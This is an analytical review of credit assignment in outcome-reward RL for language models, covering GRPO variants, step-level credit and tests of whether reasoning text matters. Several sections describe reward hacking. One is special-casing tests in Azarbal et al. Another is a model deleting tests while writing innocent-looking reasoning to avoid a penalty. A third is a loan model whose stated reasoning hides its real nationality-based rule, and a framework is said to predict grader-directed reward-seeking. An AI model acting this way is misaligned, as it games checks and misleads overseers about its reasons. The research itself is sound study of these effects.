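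One possible cause is that the policy learned to stop after its answer. The prompt contains four solved questions, so an untrained model may answer and then continue with another question of its own. The checker reads the last answer in the text and would mark such a completion wrong. Learning to stop would raise the reward, and it would also lower the highest activation of many features because the text is shorter. The correlations also pool all questions, whereas GRPO compares completions to the same question, so a feature with no overall correlation can still be linked to success within each question. The training also divided by completion length, which could add another bias.

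Training every layer made the transmission term visible. Its average size was 55.2% of the observed change for the five positive features, but only 2.1% for the negative ones. For one feature, selection contributed about +0.10 over the first three updates and transmission about −0.15. Texts that activated the feature became more common, but each text activated it less. Someone monitoring only the feature's average would have seen a decline and missed the selection in its favor.

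Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training, and the method suits that purpose. It does not work for forecasting, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model after the update.

### Varied training and general motives

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood developed the framework and tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader will reward and acts on it.

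Variety could have this effect because it leaves fewer updates to reinforce a trick that works on only one kind of task. With 1,000 updates on one kind of task, all 1,000 can reinforce such a trick. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, only ten can reinforce each trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works across tasks.

*Physics of RL* works out a version of this argument in a toy model. The model sorts completions into those that reason about reward and those that don't, and gives each type its own success rate. The type that succeeds more often becomes more common, and each type improves faster the more often the policy samples it. Both the habit of reasoning about reward and skill at it can transfer to similar environments.

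In this model, reward-seeking takes over if it starts with a higher success rate than the local skills and they don't catch up too quickly, or if its skill improves fast enough to overtake them. When that skill transfers well, more environments strengthen its advantage, and with enough of them even a very rare habit of reward-seeking can take over. The number of environments needed rises as the habit gets rarer, roughly along a straight line on a log-log plot.

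The result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that skills learned in other completions do not help reward-seeking ones. The post describes this as unrealistic, but predicts that such sharing would make reward-seeking more likely. One reader objected that the model ignores the effort of learning a skill. If reasoning about the grader works only when the local skill has also been learned, it may not be worth learning at all.

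Reward-seeking spreads here because it raises the chance of success, or comes to do so. If a remark about the grader never changes what the model does, samples with the remark would succeed as often as samples without it, and the argument from variety would give no reason to expect the remark to spread. But if the remark leads to a separate branch with its own skills, the more common branch can come to succeed more often just because the model practices it more.

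### A trait that survived perfect labels

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) appears to show that training reinforces the thoughts in successful completions even when the behavior they point to never earns a reward. The paper's coding problems included an incorrect test case. A model could hack such a problem by special-casing, which means writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer.

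The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem from GPT-4o-mini under a system prompt that encouraged hacking. They used another language model to filter out solutions that hacked, then removed two or three hacks it had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples without that system prompt. The trained model hacked more often than before, although none of its training examples contained a hack.

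The reasoning in those examples may explain the result. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. Alex Turner, who encouraged the project, thinks the result supports his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. On this view, selecting honest solutions also reinforced the thoughts about cheating that came before them.

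But the experiment changed the prompt between sampling and training, and that change breaks the cancellation. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the logit of a token $a$ by its frequency in the data minus its probability under the policy. Suppose first that the same prompt is used throughout, and that the filter keeps only successes. The frequency of $a$ in the data is then $\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)/V(s)$, and the average push is

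$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)}{V(s)}-\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)}{V(s)} .$$

With the same prompt, the average push towards a thought $a$ is zero if the thought is irrelevant, as in reinforcement learning, and negative if it makes hacking more likely. When the prompt changes, the probability of $a$ changes too. Suppose the policy thinks about the tests in 60% of completions under the encouraging prompt, which the filter reduces to 50%, and in 20% under the ordinary prompt. The average push towards the thought is then $0.5-0.2=+0.3$. The filter contributes −0.1, and the change of prompt contributes +0.4.

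Hacking can rise even though the examples discourage it. Suppose the thought originally occurs in 20% of completions and leads to a hack in 40% of those. The policy then hacks in $0.2\times0.4=8\%$ of cases. After training, the thought might occur in 50% of completions and lead to a hack in only 30% of those, for a total of 15%. One reader of the post similarly suggested that the model's reasoning is easier to change than its final answers.

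Results from other OpenAI models fit this account. Azarbal and colleagues trained three of them on the examples from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o then hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before training, hacked less. If those two also reasoned about the tests more often than GPT-4o-mini did in the examples, imitation would have reduced both behaviors. For every model, removing the encouraging prompt from the training data led to more hacking than standard training. This supports the role of the prompt, but the evidence is imperfect because standard training kept the encouraging prompt, and some of what a model learned under it may not have carried over to a test without it.

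Another possible explanation is that filtering removed the problems where hacking is easiest and left those where a model can get no closer to hacking than talking about the tests. Drawing ten samples per problem reduces this selection effect, since most problems then yield at least one honest solution. The examples could also carry hidden statistical traces of the prompt, which models of the same kind can pick up from unrelated text. Such traces are unlikely to explain everything, because the training also affected other OpenAI models. Training on the answers alone would show how much the written reasoning matters, and Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable.

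The change of prompt is therefore the most likely reason that filtering by outcome did not remove the trait. Developers sometimes make the same change on purpose, to train the effect of a helpful prompt into a model. The experiment is a reason for caution about that practice, and about any training on text that a different policy wrote. It doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the same prompt for sampling and training, strengthens thoughts about cheating that the model doesn't act on.

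### How a useless trait can spread

Training can make a useless trait more common if the trait tends to follow a useful choice made earlier in the completion. For example, a passing thought of misleading the user may be more likely when the reasoning is long. If that thought occurs in 4% of long completions and 1% of short ones, and training raises the share of long completions from 30% to 80%, the share of all completions containing the thought rises from 1.9% to 3.4%. This is an ordinary result of maximizing reward, and it would happen even if each token received ideal credit.

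The trait can also accompany the useful choice, as in the simulation by Soubki and colleagues. An opening such as "Let me find the flaw in this" might lead to both careful checking and a hostile tone. The reward favors the opening because of the checking, so the hostile tone becomes more common too. This also follows from the objective, given the options that the policy samples. If another opening leads to equally careful checking in a friendly tone, the reward doesn't favor either one, and the more common opening tends to displace the other.

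Coupling can spread the trait to places where it has no use, as it spread "Check" from long calculations to short ones in the earlier example. This is spurious reinforcement, and larger groups don't remove it. But the update is still an unbiased estimate of the true gradient of expected reward across all the problems, so the error comes from how the network generalizes.

Division by length, clipping and a change of prompt, however, each bias the average update away from the gradient of the reward. Developers can correct these biases in the algorithm or the data. For a change of prompt, they could in principle weight each example by how likely the model would have been to write it under the training prompt, but such weights become extremely noisy over thousands of tokens.

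To tell these causes apart, researchers could cut stored completions off just before the trait appears and compare the trait's probability under the old and new policies. If that probability is unchanged but the trait has become more common overall, the new policy is more often making an earlier choice that leads to the trait. If the probability has risen, repeating the training without the bundled choice, or without the problems where the trait helps, would show whether bundling or coupling is responsible.

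Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward. This would work against the trait in all of these cases, as long as the penalty's scorer detects it reliably.

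## Training experiments with credit assigned step by step

Training with finer credit tests whether noise makes uniform credit inefficient. In the plain algorithm, uniform credit and ideal per-token credit give the same expected update. If noise is the problem, a method that keeps this update and only removes noise should therefore train a better model. Other methods weight tokens by some measure of importance, which changes the expected update, so their gains may have a different cause. These experiments all measure accuracy, not the spread of useless tokens, so they test the common claim only indirectly.

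### Sampling continuations to value each step

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, uses a language model's ability to resume writing from any prefix. It splits each completion into reasoning steps and samples $K$ new continuations from the policy at each boundary between steps. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the value of the prefix ending at that boundary. A step's advantage is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it.

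In one example, the task is to find $a/b$ when $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ is purely imaginary. Starting from the prompt, the policy solved the problem in 40% of attempts. An opening sentence saying that the product can be expanded left the rate at 40%, so it received no credit. The expansion raised the rate to 100% and received a credit of 0.6, and the steps after it received none. Most steps in the data had little or no advantage.

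The estimated advantage after a token averages exactly $Q-V$ for any number $K$ of continuations sampled per boundary, so $K$ affects only the variance. For a step that doesn't change the chance of success $V$, that variance is $2V(1-V)/K$. Under uniform credit with an accurate group baseline, it averages $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt. Early in a completion $V$ is close to $p$, so one continuation per boundary gives twice the variance of uniform credit and nine give less than a quarter of it. Near the end, the sampled estimate also avoids the variance that uniform credit leaves on closing words.

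Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models on competition problems (MATH) and school problems (GSM8K), with $K=9$. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | RLOO | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.5 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.3 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 75.3 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

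The most direct test of the noise diagnosis varied only $K$. On MATH, the smaller model reached 19.9% with one continuation, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. Since $K$ does not affect the average advantage, lower noise probably caused the improvement.

PPO's value network is supposed to provide the same information without sampling. When Kazemnejad and colleagues used it to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. This may explain why dropping the network, as GRPO does, often reduces performance so little.

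Every method trained on 64 completions per question, but this count omits VinePPO's continuations, so the comparison in the table favors VinePPO. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger.

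### A baseline that changes along the completion

A cheaper way to reduce noise is to choose a better baseline from the completions already in the group. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, replace the group's mean reward with a weighted mean that changes from token to token. At position $t$ it is

$$B_t=\frac{\sum_i W_{i,t}\,r_i}{\sum_i W_{i,t}},\qquad W_{i,t}=\sum_{j\le t}\Big(1-2\pi(y_{i,j})+\sum_v\pi(v)^2\Big).$$

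Each term in $W$ is the squared length of a token's score with respect to the logits, computed from the policy's probabilities at that position. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, drawing the common one adds 0.02 to $W$ and drawing the rare one adds 1.62. Li and colleagues call $W$ realized energy, and it measures how much a completion has contributed to the noise so far.

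Suppose two correct completions each have an accumulated energy of 10 and two incorrect ones each have 30. The baseline is then $20/80=0.25$ instead of the ordinary mean of 0.5. The correct completions have an advantage of +0.75 and the incorrect ones −0.25, so the noisier completions get smaller weights. The energy-weighted sum of squared advantages falls from 20 to 15. While all completions are still identical, their energies are equal and the baseline is the ordinary mean, so the updates to a shared opening still cancel exactly.

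The average update stays almost the same. A completion's own reward enters its baseline with a weight that depends on the token just sampled. This causes a small error, which Li and colleagues accept. If each of four completions has an energy of about 150, sampling the rare word instead of the common one changes that token's weight by about 0.3%. Leaving each completion out of its own baseline would remove the error.

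"Optimal" is too strong a name, because the derivation assumes that the scores of different tokens in a completion tend to point in similar directions. On average they can't, since a later token's score averages zero whatever came before it. The baseline is better understood as a heuristic that works in training, where it did better than a version that weighted each completion by its current token's energy alone, without the running total.

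Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems in a single response, and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them using Python code over up to five turns. The best average score across four benchmarks during training was 61.5% with the new baseline and 57.0% with GRPO in the first setting, and 58.4% and 45.6% in the second. With four completions per prompt, the new baseline did about as well as with 32 while using about two thirds fewer tokens.

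Much of the gain comes from avoiding collapse. In the multi-turn setting, most other methods collapsed within about 100 steps. Corrections for the mismatch between the sampling and training programs helped in the single-turn setting but not in the multi-turn one. These results support the view that noise contributes to such collapses, including those Deng and colleagues saw in search agents, but they aren't conclusive. All methods used the same learning rate, and a lower one might also have kept GRPO stable.

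### What finer credit costs

Reducing the noise in an update is worthwhile only if the same computation couldn't improve training more in another way. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in 1,668 training runs on six small models. Before each study, they wrote down its hypotheses, main comparisons and margins. They gave every method the same budget of generated tokens and also compared the methods at equal training time.

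The main candidate resembles VinePPO. It cuts each completion at five fixed positions, samples $k$ continuations from each cut, and credits each segment with the change in estimated success. It then adds this credit to the completion's ordinary advantage. With $k=4$, the continuations make up 91% of all generated tokens. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the average continuation is half as long as a completion, so the 20 continuations for each completion contain as much text as ten completions, or 10/11 of the total.

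The runs suit the question well because they avoid several biases that complicate other studies. Each iteration sampled eight completions for each of eight prompts and took a single step, without clipping or a drift penalty.

Before training, Singh and colleagues measured how efficient each kind of update was. For an update $u$ and an independent estimate $h$ of the gradient of expected accuracy, efficiency is

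$$\frac{\big(\mathbb E\langle u,h\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb E\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Efficiency per update rises when the update points more reliably along the gradient. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the Monte Carlo reward with $k=4$ was 1.56 times as efficient per update as ordinary GRPO, and it led by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. Uniform credit therefore wastes information that each completion contains.

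But the Monte Carlo reward uses about eleven times as many tokens to get this information. When noise dominates an update, doubling the number of completions roughly doubles its efficiency, so a factor of 1.56 is equivalent to about 56% more completions. With the same 12.25 million tokens, GRPO made 584 updates, while the Monte Carlo reward made only 50 and finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, the gap was only 7.8 points, because a GPU can generate many continuations at once and the model never trains on them.

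Fewer continuations lose less. The table compares three settings with GRPO over twelve new random seeds, with differences in percentage points.

| Continuations per cut | Efficiency per token (GRPO = 1) | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The three settings were about equally efficient per update, which seems to conflict with VinePPO's gains from larger $K$. A difference in design may explain the discrepancy. VinePPO replaces the ordinary advantage with the sampled one, so the randomness of the continuations accounts for much of its noise. Singh and colleagues keep the ordinary advantage and all of its noise, and the continuations contributed only 4% of the update's mean squared length at $k=4$.

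A further study, with completions of up to 768 tokens, gave four variants as much training time as GRPO needed to use up its token budget. The reward with $k=4$ trailed GRPO by 3.3 points, and a variant that also trained on the continuations trailed by 5.2. The reward with $k=1$ and an adaptation of VinePPO each trailed by 1.1 points, though the gap for $k=1$ could be due to chance. Unlike the adaptation, the original VinePPO samples nine continuations at every reasoning step and starts from models already fine-tuned on the task. The result therefore doesn't refute VinePPO's speed advantage over PPO, which also has to train a value network.

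Singh and colleagues also tried a learned value estimate that needs no continuations. They used a simple regression on the policy's internal activity to predict the chance of success at each prefix, then subtracted this prediction from the final reward. This baseline finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens but 0.7 points behind at equal training time, because fitting it took extra time. According to the variance formulas, even a perfect baseline would help only a little.

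Pilot runs with three seeds also suggested that uniform credit is noisier. Reusing samples improved the Monte Carlo reward by 7.7 points with the same number of tokens but lowered GRPO's accuracy by 5.9 points. Repeated steps on the same batch also repeat its chance errors, which would do more harm when the updates are noisier.

Drawing more samples therefore seems to be the more efficient way to reduce noise in this setting, but the setting is narrow. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and solved mathematics problems with numeric answers. The main runs limited completions to 380 tokens, which cut off 73% of the initial samples, so under every method the models were partly learning to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens shrank from 14.3 points to 6.6.

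### A good direction can still train badly

The direction of an update does not by itself predict the result of training. In earlier runs at a higher learning rate, Singh and colleagues centered and normalized the Monte Carlo credit within each completion and added it with an adjustable weight. They compared the part of the update that no reweighting of whole completions could produce with the same part of a reference gradient. The cosine similarity was 0.84, compared with about zero for a control that shuffled the same credits within each completion.

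With a low weight, the reward nevertheless did no better than GRPO after the same number of updates, and the two were equivalent within 3 points. With a high weight, it finished 12.4 points lower. During the high-weight runs, the cosine stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy's entropy nearly tripled, and the policy drifted about 30 times as far from the initial model as in the low-weight runs.

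A cosine describes a direction at one point, but not how far training can safely follow it, and here it covers only part of the update. The credit could therefore be accurate despite the failure, but the failure shows that a method can assign credit in the right direction and still make the model worse.

### Weighting tokens by their influence on the answer

Importance-weighting methods multiply a completion's advantage by a different factor for each token. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* describes one such method, OAR, which measures a token's influence by replacing it with a padding symbol and seeing how much the model's distribution over final answers changes. Tokens with influence below a threshold get less weight, those above it get more, and a final rescaling keeps the total constant. A version that needs less compute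 estimates the same influence from a gradient.

The stated aim is to suppress noise. If a token has no influence, cutting its weight to a tenth cuts the variance of its update to a hundredth. But as in Sullivan and Koller's division, the weight now depends on which token the policy sampled, so one of two equally good tokens can gain probability on average.

A token's influence on the written answer also differs from its $Q-V$. In a completion that writes "425 − 17 = 408", the choice of 17 over 24 decided its success, but masking "17" leaves 408 in the text for the model to copy, so "17" may get a low score. Masking "408" affects the answer more, even though the policy would nearly always have written it after "425 − 17 =".

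OAR raised average accuracy over several mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 51.3% to 53.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.3% to 59.5% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Updates took 4.2 times as long per token with the masking version and 1.4 times as long with the gradient version. An ablation of the gradient version casts doubt on noise suppression as the explanation for the gains. When it suppressed low-influence tokens without boosting the others, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 70.1%, below GRPO's 75.8%. Suppressing those tokens should have helped if their updates were only noise.

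In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) mask whole spans, such as an equation or a sentence, and measure how much the log-probability of the completion's answer drops. They give the tokens in each span a weight from 0.5 to 4 according to the drop. For comparison, they also train models with inverted weights and with random weights from the same range. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over three seeds. The uniform baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

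| Model | Uniform | By importance | Random | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The inverted weights did worst on every model, so the importance scores contain useful information. This control can't separate noise from bias, because inverting the weights changes both. The gains are also small, and only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant at the end of training. On coding problems the method had no consistent benefit, and it increased training time by 32% to 74%.

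The random weights are more informative about noise. They don't depend on the token, so they leave the direction of the average update unchanged. But they raise the mean squared update of a token, relative to its average, by about 20%, or by 33% in OAR's version, which draws weights between 0 and 1. In the six comparisons across both papers, accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.2 points. A moderate increase in token-level noise therefore has little effect on accuracy, which makes it less likely that importance weighting gains one or two points by removing a similar amount.

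Khandoga and colleagues also make a version of the common claim when they conclude that uniform credit reinforces "distractors", the 3.5% of spans that made the answer more probable when masked. They note that 76% of the distractors came from incorrect completions, where uniform credit lowers their probability. That share means little by itself, because 83% of all spans came from incorrect completions. More importantly, they measured the probability of whatever answer the completion gave, so a distractor in an incorrect completion is a span that made the wrong answer less likely, which may be a good thing.

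### Why opposite weightings both report gains

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) lowers the weight of the most sensitive tokens, but it defines sensitivity differently from OAR, so the two methods are not simply opposites. He, Wu and Wang take a finished completion, tell the model beforehand either that the solution is excellent and correct or that it is terrible and wrong, and measure how far each token's log-probability shifts. The larger of the two shifts is the token's sensitivity.

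Large shifts occurred mostly at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", and small shifts at digits and mathematical symbols. Lowering the weight of sensitive tokens therefore moves credit from connecting words to calculations. Khandoga and colleagues' method has a similar effect, since chains of calculation were 11 times as common among its most important spans as among its least important.

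The method reduces a sensitive token's weight by at most 20% and then rescales all weights to keep their average at one. It raised average accuracy on five competition benchmarks from GRPO's 49.0% to 53.7% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 71.2% to 73.3% on Qwen3-4B. It's hard to attribute these gains to lower noise. Fewer than 18% of tokens were sensitive, so even if they had caused all of the noise, its variance would have fallen by only about a third.

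In the same paper, He and colleagues also raised the weights of sensitive tokens by up to 20%, and this beat GRPO too, though by less. The two changes can't both be removing the same noise. Each may change the average update in its own helpful way. For example, lowering the weights led to longer completions, which grew from about 10,000 to 11,500 tokens while GRPO's stayed below 10,000. Or the GRPO run may have been so weak that many small changes would have beaten it. Singh and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B improved GRPO by 1.9 points, which is about the size of OAR's gains. Without a tuned baseline and several seeds, a gain of this size is weak evidence for any theory of credit.

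Larger changes, which reduced the weights of sensitive tokens by up to 50% or 100%, made training collapse. In another test, He and colleagues measured how much telling the model the correct answer shifted each token's log-probability. Where the shift was large, they used its sign instead of the sign of the advantage. This reversed the update on as few as 1.5% of tokens, yet the reward fell from about 0.8 to zero within roughly 30 updates, and the model ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but". Random weights on every token had lowered performance by less than a point. Such weights add noise, whereas the targeted changes add bias, which would explain the contrast.

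### Longer completions and tasks with tools

Finer credit should help more in long tasks, because uniform credit gets noisier when one reward covers more decisions. But sampling continuations also takes more compute as tasks get longer. With nine continuations at every boundary, a completion of ten equal steps needs extra text worth about 40 completions, and one of 100 steps needs about 445. Runs with a few hundred tokens can't show which method needs less compute at that length.

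In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) consider sampling too compute-intensive for training on long completions. They propose to credit each segment by how much it raises the model's probability of a reference answer and a reference solution, which requires generating no new text. The resulting credit is biased. If a problem has several valid solutions, a step towards one that differs from the reference can lower these probabilities and lose credit even though it raises the chance of success.

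The Optimal Token Baseline avoids the sampling and most of the bias, and it has the most relevant results on longer tasks. It beat GRPO by 12.8 points with Python over several turns and by 4.5 points without tools. Training also remained stable when Li and colleagues raised the limit on turns from five to ten and, in a separate test, the limit on length from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. These results are consistent with noise becoming a greater problem in longer tasks, although the settings with and without tools also used different models.

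Ten turns of mathematics with a code interpreter are still far from the work of an agent that spends hours on a software project. Sampling continuations would also be harder for such an agent. A partial solution to a mathematics problem can be continued from its text alone, but a software agent may have edited files or changed a database, and each continuation would then need a copy of the environment from that point.

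## Observations of trained models: reasoning text that does no work

Reasoning models often write text that their answers don't seem to need. Trained models would write a lot of it if outcome rewards strengthened everything in a successful completion, but it can also have other causes, including some in which training didn't make it more likely.

### The loan-approval model

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, compares reasoning text that does no work to organs that evolution never removed after they lost their function. It argues that training repeats whatever correlated with reward, so a pattern of reasoning can survive without helping the model answer. Its main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to decide on loan applications. The hidden reward rule was to approve every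 Canadian and reject every American. After training, 99.5% of the model's decisions on 2,000 new applications followed the rule. Its reasoning discussed factors such as income and education but never gave nationality as one.

Arditi then made the trained model answer without reasoning. Its decisions still followed the rule in 73.6% of cases, and in 81.3% when the prompt asked only for a recommendation. Arditi concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

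That conclusion is too strong. Half of the applicants were Canadian, so random decisions would follow the rule 50% of the time. Without reasoning, the model therefore kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The format accounts for some of the loss, since changing the prompt recovered eight points. *Why2Speak* (2026) likewise found that disrupting the format of a model's reasoning changes its answers, so removal tests overstate how much the model depends on the content.

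Another of Arditi's tests suggests that the model did use its reasoning. He and his colleagues took 1,200 completions whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, and had the model decide again after the same reasoning. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so they followed the reasoning rather than the nationality in the prompt. The reasoning itself had come to depend on nationality. When one applicant's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the model played down the deficit if he was Canadian and treated it as a serious risk if he was American.

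The model could therefore apply the rule directly, but it usually did so through the tone of its reasoning. Its remarks about the deficit misrepresent the reason for its decision, but they still affect that decision. A favourable remark about a Canadian makes approval more likely, so $Q$ exceeds $V$ and training should reinforce the remark, which means the reinforcement is not spurious.

The mentions of nationality are a better example of idle text, because most of them only repeated the application. They appeared in 42.8% of completions before training and 43.9% afterwards, which is consistent with an expected update of zero. However, training also penalized drift from the initial model, and this penalty also keeps the frequency of idle text stable. When the rule was based on gender instead, mentions of gender rose from about 75% to 98%. The study doesn't report repeated runs, so this rise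 could be due to chance.

Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on other attributes. After training, the model tended to use an attribute more in its reasoning if using it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones. They take this as evidence that correlation with reward is enough to reinforce reasoning text, even if the text doesn't help. But in their own example, the text does affect the answer. Suppose the rule is to approve applicants whose expenses exceed their income. A model that discusses income will usually apply the opposite, sensible rule and get the answer wrong. Discussing the applicant's degree avoids this mistake, so it leads to a higher reward than the average from the same prefix and earns credit.

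The post also relies on cancellation without naming it. It says that once a model can find the answer equally well with or without explicit reasoning, training favours neither. This is the case $Q=V$. The post uses the common claim only at the start of its argument, where lucky approvals of Canadians reinforce whatever reasoning came before them. This reinforcement is only noise when the reasoning is irrelevant.

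One commenter doubted that the post's other examples show what ordinary outcome training does. In one, OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by deleting the tests, and penalised it for writing about plans to do so. The model then wrote long, apparently honest attempts before deleting the tests. This was not pure outcome training, because the penalty applied to the reasoning itself. The objection largely doesn't apply to the loan task, where the reward covered only the format, the validity of the recommendation and its correctness.

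The same commenter expected most useless text to disappear if developers penalised length. The post's author agreed that this would probably work, but warned that it could teach models to hide more reasoning in fewer words. The theory supports the commenter's prediction, because under a length penalty every useless sentence lowers the reward, so its expected update becomes negative.

### Measuring whether the answer depends on the reasoning

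Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested many more tasks and compared models before and after training. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens. Then

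$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. CIR is zero if the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning makes sense on its own. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the second model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

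They trained three Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

These results show that outcome rewards don't reliably make reasoning matter. CIR fell on only about half of the tasks, however, so the results don't show that outcome rewards generally make reasoning matter less. Reasoning that affects the answer can also have a low CIR. For example, if the answer's probability is 0.5 during the first half of the reasoning and 1 during the second, CIR is only about 0.11 with natural logarithms. It is even lower if a short useful passage is followed by a long useless one.

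A more direct test is to train models without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained to answer immediately did about as well as models trained to reason, scoring 5 points higher on average, so the reasoning on those tasks was mostly dispensable. On tasks where either measure ended high, models trained to reason scored 18 points higher.

Even so, a fall in CIR doesn't show that useless text became more common. CIR depends on both the text and the model reading it, so it can fall without any change in the text if the model learns to find the answer sooner. On some tasks, the useless text disappeared. For futoshiki, a number puzzle, the trained model's reasoning consisted of "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model trained to combine several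 candidate answers also often came to repeat the instructions' template, and that training it without reasoning lowered its accuracy only slightly. The disappearance is hard to explain if every token of a successful completion gains probability.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. On eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, they first fine-tuned the model on a few worked solutions by o3-mini, a stronger model, and then trained it on outcomes as before. The table shows approximate scores at the end of training.

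| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy ended at about 30% without worked solutions and at 50–63% with the larger sets. Both measures also kept rising during the outcome training that followed. This suggests the original model rarely wrote useful reasoning on these tasks, so outcome rewards had little to reinforce. The other remedy, adding CIR or SR to the reward, raised both measures and left final accuracy about the same.

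On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, outcome rewards alone raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Reasoning seems to stay useful when the model can't solve the task without it.

Comparisons of finished models give conflicting results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the reasoning of 16 models. On school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1's answers depended on more than 90% of its steps, while the answers of most general-purpose models depended on less than 18%. The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, but the models differ in many other ways. *RFEval* (2026) compared versions of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B that share an architecture and pretraining, and found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. This comparison better isolates the effect of training, but it doesn't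 show whether useless text became more likely.

### Correct reasoning early in training

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning from the start. They assume that correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$, and call this the Logic Prior. If a share $c$ of completions reason correctly, the average reward is $c\alpha+(1-c)\beta$. Before GRPO's normalisation, the average advantages are then

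$$\text{correct reasoning: }(1-c)(\alpha-\beta),\qquad \text{flawed reasoning: }-c(\alpha-\beta).$$

Correct reasoning therefore has a positive average advantage even though the checker never reads it. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly concludes that training reinforces a single step only if that step raises the chance of passing the check.

Wen and colleagues go further and state that the probability of correct reasoning must rise with every update, but this doesn't follow. A policy might reason correctly 10% of the time and always succeed when it does, take a flawed shortcut 85% of the time and succeed in 95% of those cases, and fail the remaining 5% of the time. The Logic Prior holds here, but the shortcut also succeeds more often than average and is far more common than correct reasoning. If the policy chooses among these three options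 in a single decision, one exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the probability of correct reasoning by about 0.2 percentage points.

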